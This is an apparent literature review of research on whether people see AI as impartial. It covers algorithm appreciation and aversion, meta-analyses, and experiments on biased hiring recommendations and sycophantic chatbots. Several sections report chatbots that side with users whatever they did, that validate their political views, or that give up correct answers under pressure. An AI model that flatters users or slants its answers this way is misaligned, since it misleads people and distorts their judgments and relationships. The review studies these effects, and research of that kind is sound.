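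Jung and colleagues conclude that people still notice whether a source is human or AI, but no longer consistently prefer either. If people who believe in machines also see less bias in human journalists, the questionnaire, like the Ipsos survey, may partly measure a general tendency to trust or to agree with survey statements.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, ran a preregistered experiment with 291 Americans on human and AI fact-checkers. They found that trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic. The theory predicts this, but the effect could also run the other way, because people who already trust a fact-checker may credit it with a machine's virtues.

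Positive beliefs about machines don't always make people view them favorably. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) reports that people with high trust in machines had a negative attitude toward online recommendations. High expectations may be part of the reason, since Jones-Jang and Park found that people judge an AI's failure more harshly when they had expected it to perform consistently.

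People differ in how strongly they hold the stereotype, and those differences predict how biased they think a source is. But there is little proof that an AI label activates the stereotype and so makes the output seem less biased.

### Machines that talk like people

Sundar expected a humanlike interface to weaken the machine heuristic, and thought people might then start treating the computer as a social being. This could make the computer more credible on emotional matters but less credible as a neutral selector of news.

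In the interview *對話頂尖學者* (2025), the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee points out that the machine heuristic, which is supposed to explain why people respond differently to humans and machines, conflicts with a long-standing theory that people treat computers much as they treat other people. Heuristics have more influence when people think less, so under the machine heuristic, inattentive users should show the largest difference in how they respond to humans and machines. The older theory predicts that they will show little or no difference.

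Chatbots make this conflict hard to avoid because they are obviously machines but apologise, joke and ask about the user's day. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite research showing that users attribute motives and intentions to large language models. This undermines the assumption that a machine has no motives because it has no mind, since a system that seems to want things can also seem to have favourites. Similarly, in the bus experiments, a cartoon was enough to make people expect a computer judge to weigh evidence more like a human.

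Humanlike features don't reliably change trust overall, though. In a survey experiment with 954 people, participants were no more likely to trust AI products when the descriptions used humanlike language. Such language may make a system seem warmer but less objective, and the two effects may cancel out.

Distrust of humans is more likely to still lead people to assume impartiality when the machine is a chatbot, because it doesn't require the machine to seem mechanical. A woman who thinks her manager is sexist only has to think the chatbot is less sexist. But these experiments used labels, profiles and imaginary evaluators, which gave people little to judge by except what they already thought of machines. None of them had people talk to a chatbot and then judge its impartiality.

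## When people prefer a machine's judgment and when they refuse it

Someone who assumes that a machine is impartial has a reason to take its advice over a person's. In experiments, people sometimes give advice more weight because they think it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation), and sometimes prefer a human's judgment even though the algorithm's is at least as accurate (algorithm aversion). The two studies that popularized these terms are mostly compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. Neither provides much evidence about the role of perceived impartiality, which takes different experiments to isolate.

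### How far advice moves people

Many researchers use a measure called weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, receives advice that it holds 140, and changes her answer to 120. She has moved 20 out of a possible 40, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. Researchers usually record 0 for people who move away from the advice and 1 for people who overshoot it. The measure doesn't work for someone whose first guess already matches the advice, because she has no distance to move.

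When a person making an estimate gets advice from one other person who knows no more than she does, she should generally average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Most people move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0.3 on an algorithm's advice is therefore not evidence that someone distrusts machines, since she would probably discount a human's advice as well. To test for distrust of machines, researchers have to compare the weights people give to human and algorithmic advice.

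In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore made this comparison with identical advice. In their first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The estimate was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the researchers could truthfully credit it either to those people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. The table gives the average weight of advice for this and three similar comparisons.

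| Task | Participants | "Algorithm" label | "People" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| This week's chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight again, with a university sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With the figures from the photograph task, someone who first guessed 100 sweets would raise her guess to 118 if she thought the advice of 140 came from an algorithm and to 112 if she thought it came from people. The difference is modest, but it appeared every time, even for romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average.

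The preference also held when people could choose directly. Of another 52 people in the university sample, 39 chose to hear from an algorithm rather than another participant.

People's preference for an algorithm's judgment was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment rather than another person's. In an experiment with 403 people, participants estimated where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data, they chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. They had less confidence in their own estimates than in the algorithm's, but more than in another participant's.

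Expertise also reduced the preference for algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave the photograph task and three forecasts, including one about Brexit, to 301 people recruited online and 70 professionals who worked in US national security. The online sample gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made them less accurate than the online sample when the advice came from the algorithm. They seem to have been averse to advice in general, which a study that didn't also test human advice could easily mistake for distrust of machines.

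### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The participants in these experiments never found out how accurate the algorithm was. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied what happens when people do find out. Their five studies had 2,367 participants in total, and the first one worked like this:

1. *Task.* 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They saw eight facts about each of a number of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and had to forecast how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.
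2. *Experience.* A random quarter of the participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another quarter saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and the rest skipped this stage.
3. *Choice.* Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. They couldn't mix the two or change their minds later.

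The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. But people who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of people who had watched it beat the human forecaster, and also when the human was another participant.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. The model in their study predicted students' careers from eight facts about each student, which nobody can do exactly, so it was bound to be wrong often. The finding fits research on AI failures, in which people judged a failure more harshly if they had expected the AI to be consistent.

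The designs differ in several ways, but feedback explains most of the conflict. Comparing the algorithm with oneself can't be the whole explanation, because 66% of Logg and colleagues' participants still chose the algorithm over themselves. The all-or-nothing choice can't be either, because people favoured the algorithm in that format too. Logg and colleagues took the airline task from one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies and left out the feedback. They point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. So both teams found that people start out fairly well disposed towards algorithms, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people can lose this goodwill quickly when they see errors.

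Outside the laboratory, how often people see a machine's errors depends on the task. A commuter knows within the hour if her navigation app chose a bad route. An employer who uses a screening program never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and Logg and colleagues cite hiring as an example of a decision that lacks this kind of feedback. Single results don't reveal group bias either, so a manager could use a biased program for years and, like Logg and colleagues' participants, see nothing to contradict a favourable first impression.

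### Two meta-analyses from 2025

Since 2019, researchers have run many more experiments, with very mixed results. A meta-analysis combines such results by converting them to a common scale, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In the studies here, a positive *d* means people favour AI and a negative *d* means they favour humans. If *d* is −0.21, a randomly chosen person rating a human will give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating an AI about 56% of the time. At −0.50, the figure is about 64%.

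In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires personal treatment. The average *d* was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or identifying a painting's period, but are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films. AI does these at least as well as people, but people want a diagnosis or a recommendation that suits them personally. People can also disagree about the same program. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants consider their applications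 very personal.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives averages for all four combinations, here with eight outliers removed:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seen as more capable** | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI not seen as more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top row shows that when people think AI is better at the job, they mildly prefer it if the job doesn't require personal treatment, but prefer humans by a somewhat larger margin if it does. The preference for humans is no stronger when AI fails both conditions than when it fails one, which suggests that people treat the conditions as requirements rather than adding up AI's good and bad points.

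The framework relies on coders' ratings of how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, which may not match what the original participants thought. The results also vary a lot within each cell. In the favourable cell, the range that should contain the true effect for 80% of similar studies runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies of impersonal tasks that AI does well will still find aversion. Only 106 of the 406 effect sizes behind the table come from that cell. The others come from situations in which people tend to resist AI, so a simple average across all the studies would partly reflect which situations researchers chose to study.

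The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers consumers. It combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments and finds an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. Resistance was strongest towards robots and in areas such as transport and public safety, and weaker in business and management. It shrank over time to almost nothing in the most recent years, and the change was clearest in judgments of AI's competence. More realistic experiments found smaller effects. The researchers suggest that some of the aversion reported in the literature is an artefact of research methods.

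The two analyses are close in size but cover different things. The consumer analysis covers responses to products and services, and an average across all of them is a poor guide to any one. Qin and colleagues looked at a wider range of decisions, including hiring, policing, medicine and management, and grouped them before averaging. Both analyses mix different kinds of outcome. Qin and colleagues included studies of trust, perceived fairness, the credibility of news and willingness to follow advice, among other things, and found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. A finding that people "favour AI" may therefore come mostly from ratings, with no decision at stake.

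The analyses seem to disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while *Not all AI is created equal* reports that consumers responded worst to robots. Both could be right if people respond well to robots in impersonal jobs for which they already prefer a machine and badly to robots that serve customers, but neither analysis settles this.

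The dates of the studies matter as well. The articles on Qin and colleagues' list date from 2000 to 2022, so their participants were mostly judging formulas, robots and imaginary systems. This may be why the averages across these articles show much more aversion than the latest consumer studies do.

Newer experiments also find less aversion to algorithms. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings, and participants split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their preference.

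Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some believed that economists had written the answers, and others believed that AI chatbots had. Antoniou's model separates two reasons for marking down a machine's answer. An evaluator may think that machines are less able on average, or she may dislike approving a machine's work. She accepts an answer if the quality she expects is greater than her dislike. She estimates quality from her existing beliefs about machines and from the answer itself, and she relies more on those beliefs when the answer is harder to judge. A penalty caused by a low opinion of machines' ability should therefore be largest for questions of opinion and fade when the answer is clearly right or wrong, while a penalty caused by dislike should persist.

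Participants in the experiment showed neither pattern, because they did not systematically favour the economists' answers. In theory, a high opinion of chatbots' ability could have cancelled out a dislike of them, but there was no sign of this in the data.

### Impartiality as a reason to choose a machine

Most of this research concerns accuracy. It uses tasks such as estimating a man's weight or predicting a song's chart position, which have a correct answer and don't affect anyone's interests. Logg and colleagues also asked 226 people to define an algorithm. Of these, 42% described mathematics or a calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% logic or a formula. One person mentioned consistency, saying that the same input should give the same result, but none of these categories concerned fairness or a lack of prejudice. People can give an algorithm's advice extra weight simply because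 they expect it to calculate well.

To isolate the effect of impartiality, researchers need a decision in which a human could have favourites and a machine couldn't. Chugunova and Luhan set one up with 212 people, nearly all students, from the University of Hamburg's participant pool. Players earned tokens through a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then paired the players and told them that a third party would decide how to divide each pair's earnings fairly. Each player chose whether the third party should be a human with no stake in the result or an algorithm. If the players disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

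At the start, everyone had also picked a favourite from two paintings. In earlier experiments, even minor choices like this had led people to favour their own group. In one version, nobody learned what the others had picked. In the other, the players and the human decision-maker knew everyone's choice, so a player whose partner shared the human's taste could worry that the human would side with the partner.

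If people choose algorithms because they are impartial, more should have done so once favouritism was possible. They didn't. The algorithm won 63.3% of choices when the paintings were secret and 63.9% when they weren't. It also made no difference who stood to gain:

| Player's situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Paintings secret | 63.3% |
| Human might favour the player | 63.4% |
| No reason for the human to favour either | 63.5% |
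| Human might favour the partner | 64.6% |

This is good evidence that a *small* risk of favouritism doesn't drive people to algorithms. It is weaker evidence about racism or nepotism, because few people would expect a stranger to cheat them over a painting. Chugunova and Luhan describe the test as a lower bound on the effect. Players did notice the risk, since they rated the divisions about a third of a point less fair on a seven-point scale when everyone knew the paintings. Players who thought it was hard for people to be unbiased chose the algorithm slightly more often, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

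The researchers' description of the algorithm, rather than its impartiality, may explain why most people chose it. They told players that it followed the views of several hundred survey participants on what was fair, whereas the human was a single stranger. Some players may have been choosing majority opinion over one person's, and they might have chosen a jury of several hundred people just as readily. The researchers doubt that players were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual, because cautious people were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But someone can prefer a majority's view of fairness without being cautious.

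Once they saw the results, players rated the human's decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's, even when the researchers accounted for each player's winnings or losses. So the same people tended to choose the algorithm and then like its decisions less.

The algorithm was also less consistent than its reputation would suggest. It chose divisions at random, with probabilities based on the survey answers. When one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of survey participants had left the earnings alone, so the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same. Two identical pairs could therefore get different divisions. Because the algorithm chose separately for luck, effort and talent, 13% of its decisions followed no single principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Players strongly disliked such decisions and rated them 1.4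 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. The algorithm was impartial, but players also wanted a coherent reason for the result.

### Thinking a machine impartial and still refusing it

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, varied the machine instead of the human. Between 2021 and 2023, 793 students at two Swiss universities read about an AI that decides, without any human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The AI had four versions, depending on whether it always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim and let this influence its decision. Most of the students rated all four versions.

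Consistency and empathy conflict in principle, because a judge who treats every case by the same rule can't make an exception for a defendant with a moving story. The students nonetheless wanted both. Consistency raised their approval of using the AI by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45. By these figures, they would on average prefer an inconsistent AI with empathy to a consistent one without it.

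Students who cared more about social ties and helping others were less willing to accept an AI judge, and empathy mattered more to them. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large for students well above average on this trait as for those well below it, who valued consistency and empathy about equally. Students more interested in technology were somewhat more willing to accept an AI judge, but they didn't value consistency more. This counts against the idea that technology enthusiasts like machines because machines follow rules.

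The experiment measures how much people value consistency, but not how much they value group fairness, which Schenk treats as a separate idea. The figure for consistency is also hard to interpret, because an AI that convicts one person and acquits another on the same facts sounds broken. Students may have been marking down a faulty machine more than rewarding an impersonal one. They may also have credited the empathetic AI, which is science fiction, with abilities that no real system would have.

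The setting also matters. About 69% of Swiss people have high or moderately high trust in their courts, compared with an average of 54% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Students who expect a decent hearing from a human judge have little to gain from a machine, but the experiment might turn out differently where people think judges take bribes.

Still, the result fits the other evidence. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found that people reject capable AI when they want personal treatment, and Schenk cites research on recruitment in which people were averse to algorithms because they thought algorithms couldn't recognise what was unique about a candidate. People who hope for an exception may refuse a machine because it is impartial, and some of the reluctant applicants in the American hiring survey may have had that hope.

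Belief in a machine's neutrality probably increases reliance on it most when people assess the machine from the outside, as a recruiter does, or when they expect a human judge to be against them. It has less effect, and may even reduce reliance, when the machine will judge them.

### Following advice and checking it

None of these measures records whether people check what a machine tells them. Suppose two people guess that the jar holds 100 sweets and then see the algorithm's figure of 140. One counts the top layer, multiplies by the number of layers, gets 138 and adopts the algorithm's figure, so her weight of advice is 1. The other moves to 110 without checking anything, so his weight is 0.25.

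Participants usually had little chance to check the machine's judgment. They saw a number with no explanation, and Logg and colleagues asked the people forecasting song charts not to search the internet. Participants who chose an algorithm to determine their bonus or divide their earnings did so before it had produced any output. Antoniou's participants came closer to checking because they had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, but they were no stricter when they believed a chatbot had written it.

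A high weight of advice can be justified. The advice in the photograph task was almost exactly right, so people who followed it more closely were more accurate. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm had used 314 people's estimates. The best policy was to give up one's own guess almost entirely, so the average weight of 0.34 was too low.

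Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. It can only show up when the machine is wrong and people can find out, so how often an employer follows a screening program's recommendations doesn't by itself show whether he checks them adequately. One employer may follow them all because he reviews each group's pass rates every month and has found nothing wrong. Another may overrule the program every week because he trusts his own hunches, and never look at the pass rates.

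## Whether users notice bias and error in AI answers

Automation bias takes two forms. People accept a program's wrong output, or they miss a problem because the program raised no alarm. In the first case, a recruiter might reject an applicant because the screening program scored her 60, without noticing that the program misread her form. In the second, a recruiter might hire a man with a forged certificate because the program didn't flag it. An ordinary check would have revealed either error.

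A slanted answer is harder to catch than a misread form because every sentence in it can be true. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and it replies that she behaved reasonably. To discover that it would have taken her side whatever she had done, she needs three things:

1. *A comparison.* She could retell the quarrel as her sister would and see whether the chatbot now sides with the sister.
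2. *A reason to look.* A reassuring answer doesn't give her one.
3. *The skill to judge.* If the two answers differ, she has to work out whether the chatbot was flattering each narrator or responding to different facts.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a language model pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often it cleared both narrators. A user normally sees one answer to one version, so they can't make this comparison as easily as researchers can.

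People who ask about an unfamiliar subject have no prior opinion to compare the answer with. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a little-known policy under which voters rank the candidates. Participants saw AI search results that either favoured or opposed the policy, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the results strongly affected participants' attitudes, while flattery had a smaller effect.

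### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is convenient for studying bias that users fail to notice, because researchers can instruct a chatbot to flatter users and take their side, then ask them how fair it was.

Sycophancy is also common without any such instruction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer one, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one of Naveed and Fain's tests without special instructions.

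Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot approved of their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

Participants then described their impressions of the chatbot, and they frequently called the approving one "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the paper's preprint, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report no detectable difference in how often users of the two chatbots mentioned objectivity. Neither chatbot was objective, because the researchers had told one to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and the other to treat it as unreasonable.

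The 2026 version adds an experiment in which 801 people read a single reply to an imagined conflict and rated how objective its source was. The approving reply had a stronger effect on people who saw the source as more objective. Belief in neutrality may make people less critical, or people who find a reply convincing may then rate its source as objective. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

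Politics gives clearer evidence that agreement affects perceived bias. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs:

| Participants | Topic | Models |
|---|---|---|
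| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 |
| 1,183 | Political issues, with or without facts | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini |

In the gun control experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others to one instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group talked to a chatbot that had no instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

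People saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. They were partly right about the disagreeing chatbots, which opposed whatever the user believed, but they missed that the agreeing ones were just as partisan in the other direction.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. A one-sided choice of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This bias is hard to spot because a user who is wary of compliments can discount them but can't see the facts that the chatbot left out.

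Comparing agreement with disagreement doesn't show how an impartial chatbot would fare. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval, a sign that users distinguish the two poorly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

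Naveed and Fain came close to testing an impartial chatbot. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a baseline with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

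Another 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the personas, and 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. Ratings of the sycophantic personas did not differ significantly from those of the baseline, but each study had only about 50 people per persona, so only fairly large differences would have shown up.

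These results do not establish that people distrust accuracy. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, but participants talked about matters of opinion or their own writing, where they had no correct answers to check against. They could easily tell that one persona disagreed with them, but had no way of knowing that it would keep giving correct answers under pressure.

People can fail to notice which chatbot is helping them even when a task has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to fix faulty code with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot, and the researchers classed 47.4% of interactions with it as unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% for the other. Yet 71% of the students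 said they noticed no difference between the two, and they rated them equally helpful and reliable.

These students could compare the two chatbots, since they used both and could measure how well their code performed. But they were beginners, who can't easily tell whether disappointing results come from bad advice or from a hard problem. The sample is small, and by design the chatbots differed only when a student had a misconception.

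### Following a biased hiring program

None of these experiments involved group bias. The largest experiment on whether people pass on an AI's racial bias comes from the University of Washington, where Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 Americans screening job applicants. It worked like this:

1. *Candidates.* Participants read a job description and five CVs. Two white and two non-white men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate's CV was for a different occupation, to catch people who weren't paying attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, signalled race.
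2. *Recommendations.* In the first round, participants had no help. In the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased.
3. *Choice.* They had four minutes to read everything and pick three candidates to interview. Because three is an odd number, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group.

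The researchers based the moderate bias towards white candidates on how three real language models had ranked such CVs. They also reversed it to see whether people would follow a bias that runs against American stereotypes. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants favoured white candidates |
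|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no preference without the AI. When the AI was moderately biased in either direction, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

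Participants' choices differed significantly from the recommendations only under severe bias. HR Dive quotes Wilson: "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But the gap between the AI's 100% and the participants' 90% doesn't show that anybody recognised the bias. If a fifth of participants had ignored the AI and chosen evenly between the groups, and everyone else had followed it, the result would also be 90%.

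Participants also saw little evidence of bias. A fair program that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time, so someone who saw one or two lopsided lists couldn't infer much from them. The four candidates were about equally good, which made following the AI a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant's choice may have been defensible even though the choices were discriminatory in aggregate.

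The experiment is therefore better evidence that human review fails to remove an AI's bias than that people miss bias they could have noticed. The result still matters for employers, many of whom rely on a human reviewer as their safeguard.

Wilson and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the recommendations. For high-status jobs, people who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones than when they had no AI. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them also changed their choices substantially in that condition. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people can follow an AI's recommendations without thinking highly of them. Participants' experience of hiring, knowledge of AI and beliefs about race made no clear difference.

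### When people do notice

An earlier University of Toronto experiment gave people much better evidence. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Four of the men and four of the women repaid. In the biased version, the predictions were wrong about all four women who repaid and right about every man. In the unbiased version, they were wrong about two women and two men. Some participants believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others believed a statistical model had. Everyone learned the true outcome after each case.

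Participants in this study could compare how the model treated men and women, because they saw people with similar finances get different predictions. They also had a reason to look closely, since their task was to evaluate the model and they could earn a bonus for judging its accuracy well. Noticing the bias took little skill, and many participants did notice it. One pointed out that the model had never predicted that a woman would repay, whatever her job, salary or credit history.

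Participants also rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the predictions were identical. Of those whose written comments the researchers could classify, 24% complained that the model was unfair and 9% that the analyst was. Two people who had seen the biased analyst praised the analyst's fairness. If people generally assumed that machines are neutral, participants should have judged the model more leniently than the analyst.

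Mok and colleagues argue that people punish an algorithm more for a biased error than for an ordinary one, because ratings of the model fell further than ratings of the analyst after the first biased error. That analysis is less convincing than the participants' comments, since one wrongly rejected woman doesn't establish a pattern of bias. Suspicion of machines can help people detect bias, but it can also lead them to see bias that isn't there. One participant who had seen the unbiased version wrote that the model seemed "most strongly biased regarding gender."

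People can also recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. Highly sycophantic chatbots scored much higher than less sycophantic ones (*d* = 2.32), so a random rating of the first kind would exceed a random rating of the second about 95% of the time. The questionnaire gave people a reason to look for flattery, which Bo and colleagues' students did not have while they were trying to fix their code.

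Some users notice a chatbot's flattery without being prompted to look for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of flattery by ChatGPT. In about 9.5% of them, users voiced serious concerns, for example that the flattery validated harmful thoughts or bad decisions. Others welcomed it, and some compared it to techniques that psychotherapists use. So users who notice that a chatbot is taking their side may keep using it for that reason. The study can't show how common noticing is, because people who never noticed the flattery wouldn't have joined these discussions.

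People also notice political slant in AI answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 language models to political questions. Respondents saw most of the models as leaning left, and Democrats often did too, though less strongly than Republicans. This limits how far the findings of Rathje and colleagues generalise. If people called an answer biased only when it contradicted them, Democrats would have seen left-leaning answers as neutral. But the survey asked respondents to look for slant, whereas someone who wants a quick explanation of a tax proposal may not be looking for it.

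Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that an algorithm can help people see their own prejudices. Participants made decisions that race, gender or age could influence, then assessed how biased those decisions were. They saw more bias when they thought an algorithm trained on their choices had made the decisions than when they thought of the decisions as their own, even when the decisions were the same. They were also more willing to correct decisions they attributed to the algorithm.

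Participants did not single out algorithms as biased. They saw just as much bias in other people's decisions, and less in their own. Users may likewise overlook bias in a chatbot that flatters them, because it repeats their own opinions, which they already consider fair.

### Belief, agreement or lack of effort

If people miss bias because they believe machines are neutral, a biased answer should influence them more when they think it came from a machine. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the experiment with 801 people by labelling identical replies as human or AI. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the supposed AI less, rated its reply as lower in quality and were less inclined to consult it again, which is the opposite of what the theory would predict. The University of Washington experiment can't be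 used to test this because it had no condition in which a human made the recommendations.

Another test is to change what people believe about the AI and see whether its influence on them changes. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. Another warned that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

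The mild banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people see the chatbot as less objective (*d* = 0.11) and trust it less. But neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or made them more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people perceive an AI without changing its influence on them.

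The figures support a weaker conclusion. The stronger banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a *d* of 0.08 and 0.09. These effects were not statistically significant, but they were nearly as large as the effects on perceived objectivity, which were. The confidence intervals allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. Because the warnings barely changed perceived objectivity, the experiment could show little about what that perception does.

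A stronger warning seems to have a larger effect. In a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, some participants read messages about possible bias in language models before a short conversation with ChatGPT. The most forceful message reduced how much ChatGPT persuaded them by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). So people's beliefs about an AI's neutrality can affect how much it influences them, at least when they have just been told to doubt it. But people can discount everything a chatbot says without noticing when an answer is slanted, and doing so would also make them less likely to accept an accurate correction.

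Agreement between the user and the AI explains the flattery experiments better. It explains why Rathje and colleagues' participants excused partisan chatbots that shared their views, and probably why Naveed and Fain's participants trusted a more accurate persona less. It can't explain the hiring results, because those participants had no racial preference for the AI to agree with, and they followed the AI whichever racial group it favored.

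Lack of effort fits the hiring results better. Participants had less than a minute per CV, and in 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15%, they picked the candidate whose CV was for a different job. Wilson and colleagues excluded these rounds, so they didn't directly affect the figures in the table, but they suggest that people weren't reading closely. More effort would still have had limited benefit. A participant who studied every CV for an hour would have seen that four candidates were qualified, but would have found no proof that the AI was biased. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study saw no difference between their chatbots, even though they were working on a demanding task.

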